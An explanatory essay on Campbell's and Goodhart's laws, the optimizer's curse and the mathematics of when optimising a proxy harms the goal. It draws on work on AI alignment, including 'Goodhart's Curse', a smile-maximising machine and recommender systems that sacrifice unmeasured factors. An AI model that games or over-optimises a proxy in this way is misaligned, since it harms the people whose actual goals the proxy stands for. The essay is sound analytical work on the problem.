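# Campbell's law and the limits of optimising a measure: can learning more factors avoid the decline?

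## What do Campbell's law and the "curse" of optimisation claim?

According to Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a number to make decisions in public life, the stronger the temptation to falsify it, and the more that reliance damages the activity being measured. The law is named after Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how to tell whether social programmes work. Goodhart's law, named after the British monetary economist Charles Goodhart, is a closely related idea in economics. People often pair these laws with a bolder claim, sometimes called a curse, that effort spent on an imperfect measure first improves what people care about and later harms it.

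People often want something that is hard to observe, such as well-educated children or stable prices, and base their decisions on a substitute that is easier to observe. The substitute is usually a reasonable one, but problems arise when people use it to guide their decisions.

### A journey that gets faster and worse

An invented example introduces most of the vocabulary. An executive has an important meeting in one city and another in a city nearby, and she cannot reach the second on time. She asks her assistant to get her there as fast as possible, meaning that he should find out whether a taxi or a train is quicker. The taxi takes about 90 minutes. The train ride takes 60 minutes, but ten minutes at each end and a 20-minute wait bring the total to 100, so most assistants would book the taxi.

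This assistant keeps looking for a faster option. A helicopter would take 65 minutes, including the drive to the helipad and boarding. A driver willing to break the speed limit could make the whole trip by road in 60. Using such a driver to reach the helipad would cut the helicopter trip to 57 minutes, and paying a landowner to let the helicopter pick her up closer by would cut it to under 55. He ends up wondering whether he could clear the street for a private jet and have a skydiving instructor jump with her onto the hotel roof.

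The executive's *goal* is what she cares about, which is reaching the meeting reasonably soon, safely, legally and at a reasonable price. Goals are usually hard to measure in full, and she didn't try to measure hers. Instead she named a *proxy*, a measured quantity that someone optimises in place of the goal. Her proxy was the number of minutes from door to door. A *factor* is a feature of the world that affects the goal. Travel time is one factor, and cost, danger and legality are others. Her proxy leaves out those last three, so they are *omitted factors*. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard somebody pursues the proxy. Here it is the number of options that the assistant searches; elsewhere it may be money spent or the stakes attached to a result.

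Let $\lambda$ be the pressure and $x_\lambda$ the plan that a search of that intensity settles on. Let $P(x_\lambda)$ be the plan's score on the proxy (minutes saved) and $G(x_\lambda)$ its value for the goal. As $\lambda$ grows, $P$ can only go up, because the assistant abandons a plan only for a faster one, but $G$ can go up or down. The plot of $G(x_\lambda)$ against $\lambda$ is the *quality-versus-effort curve*. Here it is *non-monotonic*, meaning that it changes direction. It rises while the assistant compares the train with the taxi, then turns down at some later point. After that point the assistant is in *proxy failure*, where each further gain on the proxy lowers $G$.

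We can't tell exactly where the curve starts to fall, because the story includes a measure of minutes but none of the goal. An executive with enough at stake might be glad of the helicopter, so only the decline at the far end of the curve is beyond dispute.

The taxi does well on factors that nobody mentioned because taxis are common, and they are common because they are tolerable on price, safety and law. An assistant who starts from the usual options therefore benefits from knowledge that he never has to spell out, and he loses more of that benefit the further he searches from them. The decline isn't inevitable, though, since the same frantic search might have led him to a video link, which is better than the taxi on nearly everything. The example shows that optimising a proxy harder *can* make things worse, but not how often it does.

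### Campbell's two laws

Campbell came to the problem from government statistics. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he suggested that figures such as the unemployment rate resemble votes in an election once they become a regular part of political decisions. From there he arrived at some "pessimistic laws", although later writers tend to quote a single law.

Campbell's law claims that the more heavily people lean on a social statistic when they make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The law covers the activity behind the number as well as the number itself, because the indicator also becomes more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

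Corruption of a measure and distortion of the activity it tracks can occur separately. A police force that leaves complaints out of its records makes its crime figures inaccurate, but may police the streets exactly as before. A factory that makes only enormous nails can report its tonnage accurately while its customers go without the nails they need.

Campbell hedged. He limited the laws to "at least for the U.S. scene" and called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", while adding that he took it seriously. (Three pages later he was less careful, and offered the literature on Soviet factories as a sign that the problem might be universal.)

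Campbell's opening anecdote compares votes with census returns in Chicago. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people in the region trusted the census and distrusted the voting figures. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had until recently ignored the census, even neglecting for decades their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each count. He had no figure for how wrong either count was, so the anecdote compares only their reputations.

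Campbell's police example, drawn from research Skolnick published in 1966, concerns American departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could fail to record a complaint, or delay recording it until they had solved the case, and no independent record would expose them. Plea bargaining, in which a prisoner agrees to plead guilty in return for an agreed punishment, had a worse effect. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the better his bargain. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. Both laws apply here, since the clearance rate becomes unreliable and the courts reward offenders for admitting to more crimes.

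Moves like these are *gaming*, because they raise the proxy and do nothing for the goal. In the Texarkana school experiment, contractors taught struggling pupils with machines and individual instruction, and their pay depended on each child's gain in test scores. They gamed the final test by teaching the answers to specific questions on it. They argued that the contract had defined the goal as a better score on that test, and that the proxy was therefore the goal. Campbell disagreed. He thought that achievement tests might be good indicators under "conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose that value and distort the teaching once the score becomes the aim.

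An outside evaluator uncovered the coaching. An *audit measure* serves the same purpose. It is a second measure of the goal, used only to check the proxy and never to reward anyone.

In Soviet industry, several measures of a factory's output worked well enough until planners made them targets. A target for monetary value led factories to make only one product, because retooling for another would interrupt production. A target for weight led a nail factory to make its largest nails, and a target for the number of items led it to make its smallest.

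Officials introduced the body count in Vietnam as a reform, because the American and South Vietnamese militaries had been issuing estimates of enemy casualties that were unbelievably large and that nobody could verify. The new figure was deliberately conservative and counted only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. The military then used the count to judge individual battalions, and having bodies to count became an aim alongside or instead of older ones such as control of territory. Campbell went as far as to blame this pressure for Lieutenant Calley's part in the massacre at My Lai, but that is conjecture, since he offered no evidence about Calley's motives.

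The laws are statements of degree ("the more ... the more"), so a proper test would follow one indicator through several levels of pressure. Most of Campbell's anecdotes show only a high level, and they come from indicators that somebody had already found to be distorted. Campbell knew that others are more reliable. In his earlier article *Reforms as Experiments*, he had looked at Chicago's crime figures before and after Orlando Wilson reorganised the city's police and their record-keeping. Reported petty larcenies shot up, evidently because patrolmen had been leaving complaints out, while homicides, which are harder to leave out, hardly moved. By 1976 he was recommending that researchers study the census and the cost-of-living index to learn why they seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he assumed, against Ridgway's doubts, that several imperfect indicators would do better than one.

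### Goodhart's joke, and who came first

Goodhart coined his law as a joke about a failure that his own work had contributed to. At the Bank of England around 1970, he had estimated the demand for money, which is how much money people want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, though it held up for narrow money. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the new regime, which had led banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates.

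Other countries had similar trouble between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart noticed that the breakdown was almost always worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. So at a conference in Sydney in 1975 he offered "Goodhart's Law": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He says its serious point is the one made by the Lucas critique, an economic argument from the same period that changing how people are controlled changes how they behave. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may ignore it when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result.

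Goodhart's observation has a second possible explanation, which involves no change in anybody's behaviour. He reports that central banks tended to adopt the monetary aggregate whose link with incomes had been the most stable up to that date. The link that looks steadiest among several noisy ones probably owes part of its record to luck, which doesn't carry over, so the chosen aggregate's link would have weakened somewhat more than the others anyway. This is related to the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. We can't tell from his account how much of the collapse this explains.

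Most people now know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* records that she had examinations in mind. Once everybody expects an upper-second-class degree, the class of a degree no longer distinguishes between students. Her sentence is much easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it drops his "tend to" and covers any measure, whereas his was about statistical relationships.

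Campbell seems to have a better claim to priority than Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, grant that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Manheim cites Jeff Rodamar, who investigated the question and decided for Campbell. The research note *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions* dates Campbell's talks to May and October 1974 and Goodhart's conference to July 1975. The opening note of Campbell's paper supports the May date, as it mentions a version he presented at Visegrád in Hungary that month, but it doesn't make clear whether that version already contained the two laws. Campbell was already warning in 1969 that work with social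 indicators would tend to make the indicators the goal of social action, in place of the problems they imperfectly reflect.

### Stops informing, stops improving, falls

Writers quote all these formulations more or less interchangeably, and in doing so they run together three claims that need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that someone who knows the proxy $P$ can no longer infer much about the goal $G$. Strathern's sentence, Goodhart's, and the part of Campbell's law about the indicator all amount to this. It implies nothing about whether the goal is doing well or badly. If every student gets the same class of degree, the class is useless for sorting them, but they may all have learned more than their predecessors. Likewise, when a money-demand equation breaks down, forecasters can no longer rely on it, but inflation may have risen or fallen.

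A stronger claim is that the goal stops improving. $P$ keeps climbing while the curve of $G$ goes flat, and further effort is wasted.

The strongest claim is that beyond some pressure $\lambda^*$, optimising harder lowers the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant cover both stalling and falling when they describe a metric that people use until "further optimization is ineffective or harmful". The difference matters to the person making the decision, because carrying on only wastes effort if the goal has stalled, but if the goal is falling, doing less would save effort and give a better result.

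The part of Campbell's law about the process comes closest to this claim, but Campbell described distortion that grows with use, with no early rise in which using the indicator helps. A fall also doesn't require corruption. In the journey example, the plans get worse even though nobody falsifies the number of minutes.

People often ask whether a better measure, or just more effort, would let the decision-maker avoid the fall. In machine learning, the fall is called the strong version of Goodhart's law, and the textbook example is overfitting. Engineers train a model on a fixed set of examples, but they want it to do well on new ones. At first it improves on both. Then its score on the training examples keeps improving while its performance on new ones gets worse, although models with far more capacity than the task needs often avoid this.

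The goal can also fall by different amounts. It may drop below its peak, so that $G(x_\lambda) < G(x_{\lambda^*})$, or further, below where it stood before any optimisation, so that $G(x_\lambda) < G(x_0)$. Suppose that without her assistant's help the executive would have arrived late and missed half the meeting. The helicopter may be a worse plan than the taxi, given its cost, but still better than arriving late. The parachute is worse than arriving late, so it is an example of the deeper fall. Statements of the strong version usually refer to the deeper fall, and evidence of the shallower one doesn't establish it.

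The practical advice also differs. If the goal has fallen from its peak but is still above its starting point, the measure has done some good, and the mistake was to follow it for too long. If the goal has fallen below its starting point, the decision-maker would have done better with no measure than by following this one so far. We can rarely tell from Campbell's cases which of these happened. The Texarkana contractors made the test useless as a guide to what their pupils knew, but Campbell does not report whether those children learned less than they would have without the contractors.

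## Why does the option with the best score disappoint?

The option with the best score usually turns out worse than its score because part of that score is luck. This happens whenever scores contain random error and someone picks the highest, even if nobody has cheated or changed their behaviour because of the measure. The central banks' preferred monetary aggregates may have scored well partly by luck.

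### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the problem. The paper is about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several plans and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler define a plan's true value as the estimate an analyst would reach with unlimited time and money. Real estimates contain errors because a study might cost $50,000 when a complete one would cost millions.

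Suppose the estimate $V_i$ of each plan $i$ equals its true value $\mu_i$ on average. Someone who picks the plan with the highest estimate still has reason to expect disappointment, unlike someone who chose a plan before seeing any estimates.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example, in which three plans are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the plan behind it is worth zero, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four plans and 1.54 with ten. It grows slowly after that, and a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for thirty plans.

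The proof takes a few lines. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $j$ the plan that is truly best. Then $\mu_j \ge \mu_{i^*}$ and $V_{i^*} \ge V_j$, so

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j .$$

The right-hand side averages zero, because which plan is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates. The left-hand side, which is the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed, equal in size or independent of one another.

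The disappointment is greatest when the three plans are equally good. When their true values differ, the analyst picks the best plan more often and the disappointment shrinks, though not as fast as Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) fixes a mistake in their simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported, even though the analyst picks the best plan 73% of the time.

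An error does less damage when all the plans share it. For example, estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is there. If that guess is too high, it inflates every estimate but doesn't give any one plan an advantage over the others.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. This is clearly right when the three plans are equally good, because the analyst loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate, and her only mistake is to expect 0.85.

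### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about a plan's value. The analyst writes down a *prior*, meaning what she believed about the plans before the study, and a description of how noisy the study is. She combines them with the estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, and ranks the plans by the averages that result. If the prior is normal with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate $V$ has error variance $\sigma^2$, the revised estimate is

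$$\mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - \mu_0).$$

Bayesian adjustment moves surprising estimates back towards the prior, and it moves noisier estimates further. If the prior and the noise figures are right, the winner's revised estimate will be correct on average, given the estimates the analyst has. The raw estimates lack this guarantee even when their errors are unbiased. Unbiased errors mean only that repeated estimates of the same plan would average out to its true value, which the analyst doesn't know.

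If every estimate is equally noisy and every plan has the same prior, the revision shrinks all the estimates by the same fraction and doesn't change their order, so she makes the same choice but expects less from it. When some estimates are much noisier than others, the order can change, and Gelman's reassurance no longer holds.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online article about AI safety, describes a choice between ten actions. Five are each worth $10, and our estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and our estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the ten estimates belongs to a losing action about nine times in ten. Although all the estimates are unbiased, somebody who always takes the highest loses about $17 on average, while somebody who picks at random loses only $5. An analyst who knew how noisy the estimates were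 would give the noisiest ones almost no weight and take one of the $10 actions.

The remedy depends on having the right prior and the right noise figures, and Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get them. A related objection, from Arbital, is that a search over enough options will find ones for which the prior or the noise figures are wrong. An analyst who thinks the wild estimates have a standard deviation of $2 will correct them far too little and pick a losing action as confidently as before.

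### Goodhart's Curse, and a goal that keeps rising

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, coined the phrase "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. He was concerned about a powerful AI that pursues an imperfect statement of human values. Such a system searches for high scores on the proxy, and these are especially common where the proxy overstates the goal, so it tends to choose overstated options even without any intent to deceive. The more options it can search, the larger the overstatement it will find.

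The article concedes that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the goal suffers, and it credits the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with an example in which the goal does very well. His example is easy to work through with numbers.

Let $M$ be an option's score on the proxy (the last section's $P$), and suppose that $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is its value for the goal and $\xi$ is an error. Let $G$ and $\xi$ be independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They have the same distribution and they add up to $M$, so neither can account for more of a high score than the other, on average. Each accounts for half:

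$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}.$$

This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to go with less extreme true values. If we draw 100 options and keep the one with the highest score, its score averages about 3.55 and its value for the goal about 1.77. With 10,000 options, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. The gap between score and value grows from 1.77 to 2.72, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the value rises by the same amount.

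A person who could observe $G$ directly would get 2.51 from the best of 100 and 3.85 from the best of 10,000. Choosing by the noisy score loses about 29% of that value in both cases, but searching harder still improves the result. More generally, the goal accounts for a share $\sigma_G^2/(\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2)$ of any high score, where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$ are the variances of the goal and the error. Learning about an omitted factor may raise that share by shrinking the error. But the share stays above zero even when the error is very large, so in this model quality never falls as effort increases.

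### Errors with heavier tails

The curve keeps rising because very large normal errors are rare. Among normal errors of at least four standard deviations, fewer than one in a hundred reaches five. A very high score is therefore much more likely to come from a good option with a fairly large error than from a mediocre option with a huge one.

The *tail* of a distribution describes how fast the probability drops as values become more extreme. A normal distribution has a light tail, while a power law has a heavy one, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks only like $x^{-k}$ for some fixed $k$. With $k = 2.5$, an error above 100 is almost as likely as an error above 99. If meeting the goal can add at most 1 to the score, it hardly affects which option wins when errors are this large, and the top score goes to whichever option had the extreme error.

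El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out several cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by score and track the average goal of those options as $\alpha$ shrinks. Every case in this table assumes that the goal and the error are independent.

| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
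| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Rises, then falls |

The exponential distribution is the borderline case. Its tail shrinks by the same factor for every extra unit, which means an option with a goal of 1 keeps the same advantage over an option with a goal of 0 at every threshold. So stricter selection eventually wastes effort without changing the average goal. That average can level off very high, at about 0.99 out of a possible 1 when the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's.

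When the error follows a power law, the average goal does fall as we select more strictly, and the fall can start early. For a goal between 0 and 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule that this becomes a danger once $\alpha$, the fraction of options we keep, is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 over all the options, we need to keep at least the top 49% to stay safe. To select the top 1% safely, we'd need a correlation of 0.99995.

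In the normal example, the correlation was only 0.71, yet selecting harder kept helping all the way to the best of 10,000. So a correlation measured on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how hard to select. That depends on how common enormous errors are, and ordinary data contain few of them. Proxy and goal can also start to diverge very late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases with two power laws, this happens only around the top one in four million, so a test of the proxy on a few thousand options would have shown no sign of it.

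A more general result covers most of these cases. If an independent error has a tail lighter than exponential, strict enough selection pushes the average goal towards its upper limit, or up without end if it has no limit. If the error's tail is heavier than exponential and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal returns to its value before selection. Log-normal errors also have a heavier tail than exponential ones, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no proof for them. Their computations showed a fall and then a second, higher rise, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last when the goal lies between 0 and 1, because a log-normal tail is heavy enough to bring the average back to 0.5 eventually.

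None of these falls goes below the starting average, because the error is independent of the goal. An option with a higher $G$ therefore has at least as good a chance of clearing any threshold as an option with a lower one, so the options that clear it are at least as good, on average, as the whole set. Heavy tails can erase all the gain from selection, but they can't make the result worse, on average, than choosing at random.

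That is less comforting than it sounds, because people rarely start from a random choice. The executive's assistant started from the taxi. The average of all conceivable ways to travel between two cities is probably terrible, so a search that ended there would have left her much worse off.

### When the error depends on the goal

The obvious objection to these models is that the goal and the error are seldom independent. A count of minutes overrates the parachute because it ignores the danger and expense that make the speed possible. Arbital's example is a machine that makes as many smiles as it can, as a proxy for happiness. Smiles and happiness go together among ordinary people, but such a machine could make vast numbers of microscopic smiling faces with no happiness at all, and it is hard to see that difference as random noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang accept the objection and say that their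 results for independent errors probably don't apply directly to algorithms in use.

If the proxy's errors aren't independent of the goal, selection is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as chance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this with an example in which every option has a value of zero or less. The errors average zero and have the same variance at each level of the goal, so a routine check of the proxy's accuracy would not reveal a problem. The error distributions differ only in that worse options have slightly heavier tails. As selection gets stricter, the top scores increasingly come from the options with the heaviest tails, and the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit. The $10 and $20 actions work in a similar way, except that the losing actions there differ openly in how noisy they are.

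Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. When only scores above a high threshold $m$ remain, the average goal is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m .$$

If the goal varies more than the error ($a > b$), the fraction is positive whatever the covariance, and the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign", because the goal grows without limit even though its correlation with the proxy among the top scorers falls to zero. If the error varies more, a sufficiently negative covariance makes the fraction negative, but then higher proxy scores went with lower goal values from the start. Joint normality gives a straight line in either case, so it can't produce a goal that first rises and then falls.

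Their other example has an exponentially distributed goal and a power-law error, linked so that very large errors occur almost only when the goal is close to zero, its lowest possible value. Stricter selection therefore drives the average goal towards zero. The average shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $b$ now stands for the steepness of the error's power law, so at $b = 4$ a threshold ten times higher cuts the average to about a thousandth. The goal falls *faster* when the tail is lighter, because large errors are then rarer and, in this model, occur at even smaller values of the goal. The rule that lighter tails are safer was derived for independent errors and doesn't apply here.

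Making the errors smaller doesn't always help either. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The average goal at a score of $m$ is $m/5$, which rises without limit as $m$ increases. Now remove the error for every option whose goal is above 1 or below −1, and leave the rest unchanged. The proxy is now perfect for the best options, but nearly all the very high scores belong to middling options, because only they still have errors that can raise their scores. The average goal at high thresholds therefore never exceeds 1. In the original version, large positive errors also lifted some of the best options to very high scores.

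El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case where the dependence has a recognisable cause. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score had a goal value of 986, while the best available was 56,539. They don't regard so simple a simulation as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows that the option with the best proxy score can do very badly on the goal even when the overall correlation is fairly high.

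The optimizer's curse explains why the gap between the score and the result widens as the search goes on, but it doesn't by itself explain why the result would get worse. With independent normal errors, the result improves. "Goodhart's Curse" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the claim that over-optimising makes things worse. The result falls back to its average only if the errors have heavy tails, and falls below it only if the errors also tend to inflate the scores of bad options. The theorems assume such errors without explaining why a real proxy would have them, though trade-offs between the factors are one likely reason.

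## Why can more effort on a measure make the goal worse?

More effort on a measure can make the goal worse because effort uses up resources, and the measure gives people no reason to save any for factors it leaves out. While there are resources to spare, the measured factor can rise without reducing the others. Once they run out, it can rise only if something else falls, and cutting an unmeasured factor doesn't lower the score.

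### Two factors and one budget

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example. Suppose we care about two things, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and the goal is their sum, $x + y$. Beauty is hard to measure, so we use $x$ alone as the proxy. Neither factor can go below 0, and a shared budget limits them:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each extra unit of a factor uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The states that use the whole budget form the *feasible frontier*, where no factor can rise unless another falls.

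We start at $(3, 3)$, which uses 16 of the 20 units and is worth 6. Neth specifies only where the optimisation ends, so we also assume that we keep beauty at 3 for as long as we can. The four spare units let us raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty. After that we are on the frontier and can raise happiness further only by reducing beauty.

| Happiness | Beauty | Goal | Beauty lost per further unit of happiness |
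|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | none |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | none left to lose |

The last column comes from the budget. On the frontier, a small rise in $x$ forces $y$ down by $2^{x-y}$ times as much, so raising $x$ increases the total value while $x$ is smaller than $y$ and decreases it once $x$ is larger. The best state has about 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64. Our path never passes through it, because we already have more happiness than beauty when the free resources run out. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness reduces beauty by two units.

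If we start at $(2, 2)$ instead, we use only 8 units and the goal is 4. Happiness can then rise to 4 without lowering the other factor, which brings the goal to 6. From there the goal falls along the same path as before to 4.25. This is still higher than where it started, whereas from $(3, 3)$ we ended up worse off than if we had done nothing. The proxy, the budget and the final state are the same in both cases.

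A shared budget also produces the kind of error that we had to assume for the theorems about selection. The proxy's error is whatever it leaves out, so it overrates states with little beauty relative to other states, and a state with a great deal of happiness has room for only a little beauty. Suppose we draw feasible states at random instead of following a path through them. Those with no happiness are worth 2.1 on average. The average rises to 5.1 for states with about 3.74 of happiness, then falls to 4.25 at the highest happiness the budget allows. This rise and fall happens without heavy tails or cheating.

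### Why omitted factors end up at their minimum

Neth's example is a case of a more general model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The model is about a designer who cannot write down everything she wants from an AI system, though little of the mathematics is specific to AI.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world has $L$ factors, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and each factor has a lower limit $b_i$. The goal $U(s)$ and a cost function $C(s)$ both increase with every factor, and a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$. The proxy increases with some of the factors and does not depend on the rest. They assume only that the optimisation stays within the feasible states and eventually brings the proxy as high as it can go.

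Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted factor is at its lower limit there. To see why, suppose it settled on a state with beauty above its lower limit. We could then give up a little beauty and use the freed budget to increase happiness. That would raise the proxy, so the process hadn't settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad, because the omitted factor may be worth sacrificing if it matters little.

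Their second theorem describes how bad the outcome can get, and it depends on a condition called compactness. For any value $u$, consider the set of all states that our resources allow and that are worth at least $u$, ignoring the lower limits. The set is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, this means that a big enough change of any kind leads to a state that our resources don't allow or that we wouldn't want. If the set is compact for every $u$, then however bad an outcome we name, optimising any incomplete proxy will end in something at least that bad, *provided that* an omitted factor can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

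The main step of the proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least $u$. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. If an omitted factor still has room to fall, we can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a measured factor, which raises the score. The new state must be worth less than $u$, because no feasible state worth at least $u$ scores higher than the one we started from. So anyone who keeps raising the score eventually reaches a state worth less than $u$.

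In the two-factor example, suppose that beauty could fall to −15. Giving up those 15 units of beauty would raise final happiness by only 0.07, from 4.25 to 4.32, and the goal would end at about −10.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a simulated website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of these four factors, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The site starts with a chronological or random ranking, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take to be good for diversity and well-being. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the site optimises the proxy, the goal rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. They tried every pair of factors as the proxy, and each time the goal ended below where it had started.

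The highest possible total is 20, with each factor at 5. A proxy that weights revenue and engagement equally ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two factors, for a total of 14.1. Pushing diversity below zero would gain nothing, because the budget limits the sum of the factors' squares and −3 uses as much of it as 3 does. This simulation therefore can't show the unlimited losses in the second theorem. A site that started below 14.1 would have ended up ahead, so the reported loss depends on a fairly good starting point.

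What turns a good trade into a bad one is a change in what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, which is how much the goal gains per unit of resources spent on a factor:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

At $(3, 3)$, the next bit of budget does as much good whether it goes to happiness or to beauty. At $(4, 2)$, it does four times as much good if it goes to beauty, but optimising the proxy still puts it into happiness. Sensitivity falls as a factor grows if we value each extra unit less or if each extra unit costs more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness follows if sensitivity falls towards zero for every factor and two more technical conditions hold. They also propose revising the proxy over time because sensitivity changes as the factors do.

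If sensitivities never change, a trade that helps once will always help. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is $x + y \le 5$, the goal is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Each unit of $x$ given up allows one more unit of $y$, which adds twice as much to the goal. The proxy leaves out $x$, which matters to the goal, but maximising the proxy still maximises the goal.

### When the end is worse than the start

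Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain proxy failure. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss. The two-factor example satisfies compactness, but someone who starts from $(2, 2)$ still gains, because beauty can't fall below 0. The second theorem describes what would happen if an omitted factor could fall far enough, but in a real case it may not be able to.

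Compactness is too strong because it rules out any goal that has a worst possible value. If no state can be worth less than 0, then "affordable and worth at least 0" covers every affordable state, and without the lower limits those stretch downwards forever. Neth replaces the goal $x + y$ with

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all the states exactly as before. From $(3, 3)$ the new goal rises from 0.9975 to 0.9986 and then falls to 0.9859. The curve turns at the same point as it did before, but compactness no longer holds. A condition that depends on how we label the value of states, when the labels make no difference to which state is better, can't be what explains the decline.

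He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* requires at least one omitted factor to be above its lower limit in every feasible state that maximises the goal. By the first theorem, every omitted factor is at its lower limit when the proxy is at its maximum, so that state can't maximise the goal.

That result is modest. The online essay *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. It is a tautology that maximising a proxy can't beat maximising the goal itself, but it doesn't follow that the goal eventually declines, and for some proxies it doesn't. Minimal Balance implies only that maximising the proxy achieves strictly less of the goal than the best possible outcome. In the two-factor example, this is true even for someone who starts at $(2, 2)$ and ends up better off.

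*Actual Balance* takes the starting point into account. It requires that some omitted factor starts above its lower limit, and that every feasible state with that factor at its limit is worse than the start. By the first theorem, optimising the proxy then ends in a state worse than the start. In the example, the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at $(3, 3)$, which is worth 6, and fails at $(2, 2)$, which is worth 4. The condition depends only on how the goal ranks states, so the rescaled goal gives the same answer.

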